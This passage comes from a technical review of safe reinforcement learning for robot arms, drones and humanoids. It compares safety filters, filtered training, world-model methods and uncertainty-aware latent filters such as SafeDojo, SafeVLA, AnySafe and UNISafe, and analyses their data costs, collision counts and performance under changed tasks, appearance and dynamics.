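Whether SafeDojo's saving in data justifies the computing it needs depends on where the trajectories come from. If they all had to come from a physical arm, and each took 30 seconds including resetting the scene, using 8,000 fewer would save about 67 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour for the arm and a person to supervise it, that would save about $4,000.

At $2 per processor-hour, $4,000 would pay for 32 processors for about 62 hours, or between 15 and 16 hours for each of the four policies in a suite, minus the time spent fine-tuning the world model. *SafeDojo* reports how many processors it used but not for how long, so readers can't tell whether the method would save money even on these assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the thousands of collisions that a physical arm would have in those trials.

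A simulator can produce the same 8,000 trajectories quickly. Most last no more than 15 seconds, so at ten times real time a single machine would finish them in about three hours. Scenes with camera images may run more slowly than the cart-pole did on Yuan and colleagues' laptop, but even at real time the job would take 33 hours on one machine, or two hours on 16. The saving in simulated data therefore can't justify using 32 processors, though the higher safe success rate might.

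Advocates of world models and of model-free methods disagree about efficiency mainly because they count different things. Advocates of world models count real trials, and by that measure SafeDojo appears to need little data. It uses 50 real demonstrations for each of five tasks, which would take about two hours to record at 30 seconds each. Advocates of model-free methods can reply that they need no real trials if the simulator is good enough, and that simulated steps keep getting cheaper to run. Schoellig and colleagues credit synthetic data and massively parallel computing with much of deep reinforcement learning's recent success in control.

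Faster simulators weaken the case for learned models when an accurate simulator already exists, as for a quadrotor or a rigid box on a table. They matter much less for a bag of sweets, because accurately modelling the friction between the sweets and the stretch of the bag takes engineering work rather than computing. Recording the 1,300 trajectories for the Skittles filter would take about 11 hours at 30 seconds each, and labelling them took another 2.5 hours. That is probably less work than building a simulator in which the sweets spill realistically.

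## Accidents during training

The Skittles filter learned to recognise a spill from 150 recordings in which a robot actually spilled sweets. A learner needs examples like these to recognise a failure, unless somebody defines the failure in advance. Spilled sweets are easy to sweep up, but nobody could collect 150 recordings of a robot arm hitting a person.

Even a clear definition of failure doesn't identify the states that lead to it. For the wheeled robot, a distance below zero counts as a crash, but 0.9 m is already too close at 2 m/s. The robot has to learn this by crashing, or somebody has to calculate it from a model of the brakes.

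The method determines whether and where accidents happen during training. AEGIS has none because its designers wrote the constraint by hand and trained nothing. SafeVLA's policy has accidents in simulated homes while it explores. SafeDojo's policy trains in predicted video, but the video model first had to learn from collisions in a simulator. Other researchers put a filter around the policy before training starts so the policy can explore without failing.

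### A learning problem with the filter built in

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. Their filter is a function φ that takes the state s and the proposed action a, and returns the action the robot will carry out. It is perfect if, everywhere in the largest safe set, φ(s, a) always keeps the robot in that set, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a would already do so. The policy then faces a filtered Markov decision process, with

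P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))  and  r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

where P and r are the transition probabilities and the reward of the original problem.

Suppose the wheeled robot is close to the wall and its policy proposes to accelerate, but the filter brakes instead. The learning algorithm records a proposal to accelerate, followed by a state in which the robot has slowed down. From such records, it would wrongly learn that the accelerator doesn't work this close to a wall.

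Their theorem makes three claims about training in this process:

- The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy's total reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the same policy, run with the same filter, is safe and within ε of the best policy that never enters the failure set.

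Safety follows by induction, because each episode starts in the safe set and every action the robot carries out keeps it there for one more step. With a fixed filter, the problem is still an ordinary decision process, in which the transition probabilities don't change over time and the rewards stay bounded. An existing convergence proof therefore still applies, but only if its other conditions, such as trying every action often enough, also hold with the filter in place.

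The proof of optimality compares two equations for the best achievable value V. If the policy may choose only safe actions, then

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[ V(s′) ] }

In the filtered process the policy may propose anything, but the reward and the next state s′ depend on what the filter returns, so

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[ V(s′) ] }

A perfect filter returns every safe action the policy proposes and never returns an unsafe one, so both equations take the maximum over the same actions. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

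### When the filter is not perfect

Training is safe if the filter keeps the robot inside some controlled invariant set, even a very small one. For training to find the optimal policy, the filter must also never block a safe action. For example, a filter designed for worn brakes still prevents every crash, but it makes a robot with good brakes slow down earlier than necessary, so training can find only the best policy under that restriction.

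The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, and that the filter stays the same throughout training and remains in use afterwards. It does not bound how long learning takes. Within these limits, a filter that interferes with exploration need not leave the robot with a worse policy, contrary to a common objection.

### No violations in 1.25 million steps

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a simulated benchmark. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed point among four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. A square wall surrounds the car in both tasks, and crossing it or hitting a pillar counts as a violation. The car's sensors produce 40 numbers in the Circle task and 72 in the Goal task, far too many for a Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) calculation on a grid.

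They therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate the HJ value and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. One compares the learned value with a threshold. The other, the rollout filter, simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car can safely slow almost to a stop in that time. They trained a task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC) behind each filter. For comparison, they ran CPO, which uses a cost budget, and SAC without a filter, where a violation ends the episode.

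Each method had five training runs per task, and the comparison covers the first 100,000 steps of each run on Goal and the first 150,000 on Circle. The rollout filter allowed no violations in its 1.25 million steps. The learned-value filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

The filtered policies also earned at least as much reward as the others. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned faster and ended with clearly more reward than any other. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car to hit the wall, while a filtered car spends the same steps on useful driving. The filter made less difference to learning on Goal, where the direct route often passes no obstacle. CPO learned much more slowly. With further training, it caught up on Goal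 but still earned less reward on Circle than the policy trained with the rollout filter.

### Accidents before the count began

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback and its value function had already trained in the simulator for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as one run of task training, and the paper doesn't report how many violations occurred in that stage. There were probably many, because trial-and-error learning can locate the edge of the safe set only from trajectories that cross it.

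With the rollout filter, some accidents also happen only in simulation. The filter tests each proposed action on a simulated copy of the car and rejects the action if the copy crashes. It predicts up to 100 steps ahead at every step, so a run of 100,000 steps could need 10 million extra simulated steps. The benchmark's physics engine can serve as the model for these predictions, an advantage that physical robots lack.

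Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the learned-value filter and kept the ones that gave high reward and few violations. On a physical robot, this search would itself cause accidents.

The result is still useful, because a team can train the filter once in a simulator and then use it to train any number of task policies, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure set stay the same. The benefit grows with the number of tasks the robot has to learn.

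### Faster learning, slower steps

A filter can also speed up learning when its model is only approximately right. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, around a figure of eight. Their predictive filter searches for a safe plan for the next 20 steps and allows for a bounded error in its model.

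In the modified training, the filter corrected every action, the reward fell in proportion to the square of the correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. This penalty lets the policy learn from a mistake before any violation occurs. It also grows with the size of the mistake, whereas a fixed penalty for violations is the same for small and large ones.

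A violation here meant exceeding a limit on position, speed, tilt or rotation, which is much milder than a crash. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path the drone had to follow, so tracking the path perfectly would violate them. This helps explain the very high violation rates for unfiltered training in the table. The maximum return, or total reward, is 250.

| Training | Steps with a violation in training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
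|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| Unfiltered, best violation penalty | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filtered, correction penalty 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

The remaining 0.22% arose because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues deliberately softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan, even when no plan met every limit exactly. With the filter on, the finished policies had no violations in the tests.

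The gain in final return over the best unfiltered method is small compared with the spread of about 14 points, but the gain in learning speed is larger. With all three changes, the policy passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training without a penalty. Each step took five times as long to compute, however, so training in the simulator still took about twice as much computing time. On a physical drone, where a step takes 20 milliseconds however fast the computer is, needing fewer steps would shorten training.

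The paper presents filtering as a way to train directly on physical systems, but its hardware tests used policies trained in a simulator. In five flights each on a real Crazyflie drone, the best filtered policy scored 316 out of 375, while the two unfiltered policies scored 312 and 264. The simulated training for these flights included sensor noise and random changes to the drone's dynamics. Under these conditions, filtered training had violations in 3% to 12% of steps, depending on the penalty, compared with 14% and 48% for the unfiltered methods.

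The filter's model was also less accurate in this setting. The largest measured error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the filter was designed for errors up to 0.052. This is a sensible way to keep the filter from blocking everything, but the guarantee no longer holds when the model's error exceeds 0.052.

### Policies that need the filter they trained with

In the table above, a policy trained behind the filter with a correction penalty of 1 had a return of 214 with the filter and only 31 without it. This happens because, in the filtered decision process, many different unsafe proposals near a limit may become the same safe action. They then all earn the same reward, so training does not favor safe proposals. A penalty on corrections lowers the reward for unsafe proposals. With a penalty of 10, the return no longer depended on the filter, although the policies still broke the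 limits when they flew without it.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) aims to train policies that do not need a run-time filter, which is hard to use on humanoid robots because of their noisy sensors and limited computing power. During simulated training, a control barrier function (CBF) corrects the policy's actions, and an extra reward term penalises proposed actions that break the barrier condition or differ from the corrected action. With a single constraint, the correction has a simple formula, so thousands of simulated robots can train in parallel without solving an optimisation problem at every step.

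The first experiment used a point that moves around obstacles in two dimensions, with 1,000 random test layouts. Policies trained with both the filter and the extra reward reached the goal in 99.0% of tests with the filter on and 92.7% with it off. Policies trained with the filter alone reached the goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter on but only 38.7% with it off, which is worse than the 51.4% for a policy trained with neither.

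The extra reward alone, with no filter at any stage, gave 91.9%, so the filter added little to what the policy learned, at least while the dynamics matched those in training. When Yang and colleagues disturbed the motion at random, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%. The filter helped more clearly during training, when the filtered runs avoided violations and learned faster. Removing the filter after training still raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000 tests.

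They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without a filter. On hardware, it steered around obstacles when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high on which a policy trained without the CBF stumbled. These demonstrations don't include failure rates. All the training took place in a simulator, so the results don't show how many times a humanoid would fall while learning on a real staircase.

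### Exploring outward from a small safe set

The filters in these experiments needed a model or a simulator before task training began. Other methods start with a rough model and a small safe set, and improve both using data the robot collects without leaving the safe set.

Suppose a designer knows only that the wheeled robot's brakes can slow it by at least 1 m/s². The robot may then travel at up to 1.41 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall. After it brakes a few times within this limit, the measurements show with high confidence that the brakes achieve at least 1.8 m/s². The limit at 1 m rises to 1.90 m/s, so the robot has enlarged its safe set without risking a crash.

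Braking may also depend on speed, so a test result at 1 m/s might not hold at 2 m/s. A Gaussian process assumes that similar speeds give similar braking, and its error bars widen as the speed gets further from those already tested. The robot can then raise its speed in small steps and test its braking at each one, as long as the error bars rule out a crash.

According to Schoellig and colleagues, the designer has to supply a first guess at the dynamics, a rule for how similar nearby states are, and a model of the noise. The method can then give probabilistic safety guarantees, which model-free reinforcement learning does not provide on its own. These guarantees depend on the designer's choices. For example, if the similarity rule assumes that braking changes gradually, the error bars will be far too narrow when the robot reaches a patch of oil.

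Oh and colleagues add that such methods generally need an initial safe set with a backup controller, and that Gaussian processes scale poorly. They cite 2017 work by Berkenkamp and co-authors that uses a Lyapunov function to keep exploration safe. Such a function works like stored energy. If a given controller always makes it decrease, the robot will settle back to rest from any state where the function is below a certain level. Data about the dynamics can then show that the controller also recovers from states at higher levels, so the robot may explore those next.

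As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine optimism about reward with pessimism about safety, much as LAMBDA did.

ActSafe provably stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, provided that its model is well calibrated and the dynamics and constraints meet regularity conditions. A practical variant for camera images is supported by experiments on standard simulated benchmarks. The main advance over LAMBDA is safety during learning, since LAMBDA met its safety constraint only at the end of training.

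### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that can start with only a definition of the failure set and some recordings from the environment. It trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the dynamics, and treats the model as unreliable wherever the networks disagree too much. It then trains a filter entirely inside the model to avoid failures and unreliable regions.

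At each step, the filter allows only the actions on one side of a boundary, and the robot takes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. A direction and a strictness between 0 and 1 define the boundary. For example, if actions range from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration) and the direction is towards braking, a strictness of 0.5 allows any action up to 0, and a strictness of 0.75 allows only actions up to −0.5 (at least half braking).

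The filter earns 1 for each step in a safe and reliable region. Leaving that region ends the attempt and costs 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A small charge for strictness discourages it from blocking more than it needs to. The filter's expected total reward Q also gives a lower bound on how long the robot will stay out of trouble in the model:

expected steps ≥ log_γ( (1 − (1 − γ)Q) / 2 )

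With γ = 0.99 and Q = 50, the bound is about 138 steps.

Once the filter passes a test, the task policy trains with the filter in place, in both the model and the environment. The new recordings make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less strict. Eisele and colleagues retrain both the filter and the policy from scratch in each round.

On a simulated cart-pole and a simulated two-legged walker, they report at least a hundredfold reduction in training failures compared with established safe learning methods, with equal or better task performance. Even so, if another method fell 1,000 times, a hundredfold reduction would leave ten falls, which could wreck a physical walking robot.

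The approach depends on disagreement between networks being a good sign of error, but networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong prediction. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the environment only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever it counts as reliable. Somebody also has to collect the first recordings safely. A program must also be able to tell from the state whether it belongs to the failure set. This is easy when failure means a pole tipping too far, but when it means spilling a bag of sweets, somebody would still have to stage the spills.

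### Collisions in a simulator

For vision-language-action models (VLAs), *SafeDojo* reports collision counts for two methods on the same benchmark. SafeDojo's world model and safety head were trained on 750 unsafe simulated trajectories for each suite of four tasks, and training the policy inside the world model added none. Training one SafeVLA checkpoint for the Spatial suite produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories, 5.7 times as many.

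*SafeDojo* chose in advance how many collisions to record, and could have stopped at any point. SafeVLA's collisions were a by-product of exploration, so the total depended on how quickly the policy learned to avoid them. Nobody has shown how well SafeVLA would perform if training stopped after 750 collisions.

This difference would matter a great deal on a physical robot. If someone needed five minutes after each collision to check the arm and reset the scene, this work would take about 357 hours for 4,282 collisions and about 63 hours for 750. Collisions in a simulator cause no damage or injuries, and the simulator can label the exact moment of contact. Avoiding some 3,500 collisions therefore matters mainly for hazards that no simulator reproduces.

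SafeDojo used no unsafe recordings from its physical arms, so the first real collisions came in the tests. In 50 trials, its robot touched the box in its way at least three times, compared with at least 22 for WoVR. These are minimums because the paper gives no collision figures for trials the robots failed to complete.

A box on a table is a good first obstacle because hitting it does little damage. For anything more fragile, the first hardware tests are a good time to add a run-time filter, even one that often stops the robot from finishing, since an unfinished task matters little at that stage. *SafeDojo* recommends run-time monitoring and human oversight when such policies are used outside the laboratory.

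## Performance on new tasks, layouts and hazards

A robot that leaves the laboratory can face four kinds of change, and each alters a different part of the learning problem. If an arm trained to put a black bowl on a plate next to a milk carton is asked to put away a mug instead, the reward changes but the hazards stay the same. If the carton is on the other side of the bowl or the kitchen lighting is different, the task and hazards stay the same, but the robot starts from states or receives images that were not in its training data. A lit candle on the table adds states to the failure set. A heavier gripper or a worn motor changes the transition function, so the same command moves the arm differently.

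A component should still work after a change if it doesn't depend on what changed. A safety filter depends on the failure set and the dynamics, but not on the reward. A trained policy depends on all three, because training combines them in one set of weights. A world model depends on the dynamics and on what the scene looks like, and the networks that score its predictions also depend on the reward or the failure set.

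| Change | Safety filter | Trained policy | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | Reuse it | Train again | Reuse it if the recordings cover the new movements, and train a new policy in it |
| New layout or appearance | Reuse it if perception still works | Depends on the variety in training | Depends on the variety in the recordings |
| New kind of hazard | Add a constraint and find a new safe set | Add a cost and train again | Keep the predictions, and train a new cost network and policy |
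| Changed robot | Correct the model and find a new safe set | Train again | Record new data |

Changes can also come together. A bowl of soup is a new hazard, and it moves differently from an empty bowl.

### A new task among familiar hazards

Filters carry over between policies. The Skittles filter prevented spills when a person operated the arm and when a badly trained policy did, and the air-hockey filter worked at every stage of its policy's fine-tuning. AEGIS, which Hu and colleagues designed to work without training, uses the same kind of constraint for every SafeLIBERO task.

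Task success carries over less well. AEGIS reduced collisions for both π0.5 and the starting policy in *SafeDojo*, but it raised π0.5's task success and lowered the starting policy's. A team that reuses a filter therefore has to test it with each new policy. If the filter is learned, the team also has to check whether the new task takes the arm to states missing from the training recordings.

In 2020, Srinivasan and co-authors trained a safety critic on one set of tasks and used it to constrain learning on others.

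For trained policies, the closest test of performance on new tasks is SafeVLA's set of practically impossible tasks, which have unfamiliar goals and instructions. SafeVLA's average cost stayed low on these tasks, but a robot that soon stops moving has few chances to cause damage. Because Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks so that every policy would fail, the results don't show how safe SafeVLA would be while completing a new task.

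SafeDojo trains four policies in each world model, one for each task in a suite. This fits the prediction that a world model can serve several tasks, but the recordings came from the same four tasks, so it is weak evidence about how well the model would predict a fifth task.

### New rooms and new lighting

A filter that measures obstacle positions can work in a new layout without training on it. *AnySafe* describes related learned filters that take current sensor readings, such as laser scans, as input and adapt to the surroundings.

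Trained policies seem to need varied training data. SafeVLA was much less safe when Zhang and colleagues trained it only in simplified one-room scenes. On SafeLIBERO, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA disappeared when the obstacle was in positions absent from the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the colours, lighting and materials in their simulated homes, first separately and then all together. They tested the trained SafeVLA policy on all three tasks without further training.

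| Appearance | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.5% | 1.85 | 92.8% | 0.37 | 63.7% | 8.98 |
| New colours | 80.4% | 3.10 | 90.2% | 1.82 | 60.2% | 15.34 |
| New lighting | 83.3% | 2.49 | 92.8% | 0.69 | 60.5% | 8.52 |
| New materials | 83.9% | 2.98 | 91.6% | 0.64 | 65.3% | 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7% | 3.21 | 90.3% | 0.41 | 58.9% | 12.50 |

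Task success fell only slightly, by 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but safety worsened more. Averaged over the four conditions, the safety cost rose by 59% on the finding task and 24% on the fetch task, and it more than doubled on the pick-up task. The paper's main results give the fetch cost in the unchanged setting as 8.08 instead of 8.98, which would make the increase 38%.

On the finding task, the policy stayed within its cost budget of 2.32 in homes that looked like those in training. It exceeded the budget in all four changed conditions, although only slightly when the lighting alone changed. Zhang and colleagues' description of the costs as "highly stable" therefore seems too strong.

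SafeVLA had much lower costs in the changed homes than FLaRe, which trains for task reward alone, had in unchanged homes. Zhang and colleagues report no results for FLaRe in the changed homes, so readers can't tell whether safety training makes a policy more or less sensitive to appearance. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. On the pick-up task, new colours alone raised the cost almost fivefold, while all three changes together barely raised it, and the table has no error bars.

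### Rules that the user adds later

A filter with a fixed failure set needs new labels and more training when the user adds a rule. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, September 2025) avoids this for some rules by letting the user specify the forbidden outcome with a photograph. In its physical experiment, a Franka arm sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush. The user may want to keep the chocolates out of one area today, then collect them there and avoid another area tomorrow.

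The filter encodes the photograph as a latent state z_c and compares it with the robot's latent state z:

ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim( p(z), p(z_c) )

The function sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The small network p is trained so that similar outputs mean similar object positions. A state is in the failure set if ℓ is at most a threshold δ. The Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) calculation inside the world model works as in other latent filters, except that the value V depends on the photograph as well as the state. During training, the algorithm picks images at random from the recordings and treats each as a photograph a user might provide.

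Suppose δ is −0.8. If the fallback policy can keep the similarity from rising above 0.7 after a proposed sweep, V is −0.7 and the sweep goes ahead. If the similarity would reach 0.85 whatever the fallback did, V is −0.85 and the filter intervenes.

Conformal calibration sets δ from pairs of images that the user considers alike, so the user can also choose how far away the robot stays. In tests with a simulated car, expanding the radius of the forbidden region from 0.3 m to 0.5 m increased the car's average closest approach from 0.38 m to 0.57 m.

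Agrawal and colleagues compared the filter with an exact solution for 50 forbidden regions in the same simulation. The filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, twice the 4.1% for a latent filter trained on one fixed region. The ability to adapt doesn't seem to cause the higher error rate, because a fixed filter with the same similarity measure missed 8.0%. Without the network p, the filter missed 48%. The world model's latent state predicted danger poorly, as Mootz and colleagues also found in their maze.

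On the physical arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that took the chocolates close to a forbidden area. With AnySafe, violations stayed below 2%. They also trained three ordinary latent filters, each for a different area, and used the one whose area most closely matched the photograph. These filters could not enforce arbitrary rules, and when the photograph showed an area between two of the three, only AnySafe identified the danger.

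These are new positions for a familiar hazard. The paper assumes that the world model has seen images like the photograph during training, and leaves unseen constraints to future work. The similarity measure also compares only object positions, so if a user supplied a photograph of a broken cup, the filter would probably just keep cups away from that part of the table.

### Asking a vision-language model what is dangerous

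AnySafe needs a person who already knows what to forbid. A vision-language model might identify hazards without such a person, because it has learned from a huge number of images with text, some of which presumably show candles, knives and broken glass. Tayal and Nambi use such a model to score frames for ShieldVLA's safety critic. If such scores measured danger, they could serve as a cost function for hazards missing from the robot's own data.

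Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a simple version in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption, without changing its weights. They trained with a Lagrange multiplier and kept the usual collision cost. They also gave a bonus for images that matched captions of good driving, and used the average match with captions of bad driving, such as a car about to hit a barrier, to adjust the multiplier.

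The results were mixed. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes with more than four times the cost budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and in the middle one it hardly changed. Part of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from cars that did very little, because 28.6% of episodes there had no cost and very low reward with the CLIP terms, compared with 5.2% without them. All the test scenarios came from the training pool, so these results don't show how well the cars would handle new hazards.

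Tetteh and Fleming also looked for a warning in the 40 steps before each collision in a race-car simulator, but none of the CLIP scores rose. Even a good warning would have had little effect through the multiplier, because the method averages the score over a whole round of training and so loses the timing of the danger.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, then investigated what such a score responds to. Their score came from the difference between an image's match with four "safe" captions and with four "danger" captions. They scored recordings of policies that had never received the score, so it could not have influenced the driving. The score fell for about 20 steps before contact, which looks like anticipation. This is compatible with the earlier result because the match with the danger captions did not rise. The score fell because the match with the safe captions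 fell by more.

The drop did not look like a response to hazards. It was 1.37 standard deviations when the hazards were far away but only 0.34 when they were near, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. The two captions that mentioned a collision without describing the track produced no clear change. Negating the safe captions barely changed the drop.

The score seems to measure how much an image looks like a racing car on a track. A car that drifts out of line fits that description less well and is also more likely to hit something soon. The score can therefore fall before a crash even when no hazard is in view.

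The signal also depended on the camera's position. In the race-car simulator, only the view from the car gave a clear drop across ten policies, while in another simulated task only the overhead views did. A team that moved its robot to a new room, or just moved the camera, could lose the signal without noticing.

A lower accident rate would not show that the confidence score works either. In one experiment, Tetteh and Fleming replaced the changing score with a constant. The policy still had fewer catastrophes than one trained without CLIP, and its catastrophe rate differed by only 1.6 percentage points from the rate with the real score, a difference that could easily be chance.

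These findings apply to CLIP scores in simulated driving, and a different design might work better. With a larger version of CLIP, or with two clearly different captions, the match with danger rose before contact. Tayal and Nambi use a different kind of model and ask it specific questions about each frame. But a team should test such scores before relying on them for a hazard its robot has never encountered. It can do this as Tetteh and Fleming did, by scoring recordings of policies that never received the score and checking how the results change with different captions and camera views.

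### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A filter could also avoid whatever its world model can't predict, harmful or not. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy describe one such filter, UNISafe, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*.

One example of the problem is a simulated car that must avoid a region no car enters in the recordings. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumps to a safe place elsewhere. An ordinary latent filter would accept the drive because the predicted ending looks safe.

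UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action. Each network gives a range of outcomes, and the filter calculates

u = H( all the predictions combined ) − average H( each prediction )

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose every network predicts that a loose block will slide between 0 and 2 cm. The outcome is uncertain, but the networks agree, so u is close to zero. If each network is confident about a different distance, u is large. It therefore measures missing knowledge rather than ordinary randomness.

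The safety margin becomes

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor and ε is the largest acceptable disagreement. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a state with an ordinary margin of 0.4 and a disagreement of 1.2 has a new margin of −0.2, so it counts as a failure. The HJ calculation then finds the states from which the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an unpredictable situation.

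Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy set ε by conformal calibration on recordings not used to train the model. This limits how often the filter treats familiar movements as unfamiliar, but it can't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because nobody has a representative sample of the dangers missing from the data.

The simulated car experiment directly tested a new hazard, because the model learned from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. The filter then recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, so the calibration of ε matters a great deal. A method that only checked whether the predicted state looked familiar recognised 56% of unsafe states, because the model's wrong predictions often look normal.

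In a second simulation, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

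UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter but intervened about five times as often. The variant in the last row avoided slightly more failures but left far more tasks unfinished. On a physical arm that played Jenga, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary filter. In both block experiments the training data included falling blocks, so these results show that UNISafe can handle gaps in the data about a known hazard. Only the car experiment tested a hazard absent from the data.

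UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions or unknown disturbances appear. The filter could therefore mishandle a candle on the kitchen table. If the encoder represents the candle as a white mug, the networks may make the same wrong prediction, and the filter will allow the arm to knock the candle over. If the candle makes the whole scene unfamiliar, every action may count as a failure, and the fallback policy will have no safe state to return to.

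### Changed brakes and stiffer bags

A hand-written model makes it easy to account for a known change in the robot. When the wheeled robot's brakes wear, an engineer only has to put the new braking power into the formula for the safe set. *AnySafe* cites methods that compute a safe set in advance for each value of a factor like braking power, so that the robot can switch between sets while it runs. Someone still has to measure the braking power, and each additional factor adds a dimension to the calculation.

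A learned component can't be fixed by correcting a single number. The Skittles filter failed on the stiffer M&M bags, even though the task and the hazard were the same. Small disturbances may be easier to handle. In Yang and colleagues' tests of CBF-RL, policies trained with both the filter and the extra reward did almost as well under random disturbances to the motion. But random disturbances are a much milder change than a different arm or a heavy load. SafeVLA's robustness tests varied appearance and goals but not the robot's dynamics.

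### From the simulator to the robot

Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot changes both the images and the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SafeVLA on a platform with two arms, robotic hands and a camera, using a version of the pick-up task. To reduce the differences as much as they could, they used a separate network to turn camera images into the positions and orientations of objects. The policy commanded the hand's movement in space, and a lower-level controller worked out the motor commands. They adjusted the simulator until its robot moved like the real one.

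The paper reports that the robot avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but it presents only videos of this, without success or collision rates. Another network supplied the object positions, so the policy avoided much of the visual problem. The demonstration suggests that safe behaviour can transfer under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about a policy that has to interpret unfamiliar camera images itself. An earlier version of the paper, written before the physical test, recommended adding physical barriers or a filter in real-world use.

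*SafeDojo* provides better evidence because it counted the results. All the collisions in its training data came from a simulator, yet the policy completed about nine in ten of its successful tasks on physical arms without a collision. However, the training data also included some real, collision-free demonstrations, so the policy had already been trained on real images. The only obstacle was a box on a table, which a simulator can reproduce well.

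Latent filters can avoid the gap by learning from the physical robot, as the filters for Skittles, chocolates and Jenga all did. However, this requires collecting failures on real hardware. The Jenga recordings included 90 failed attempts.
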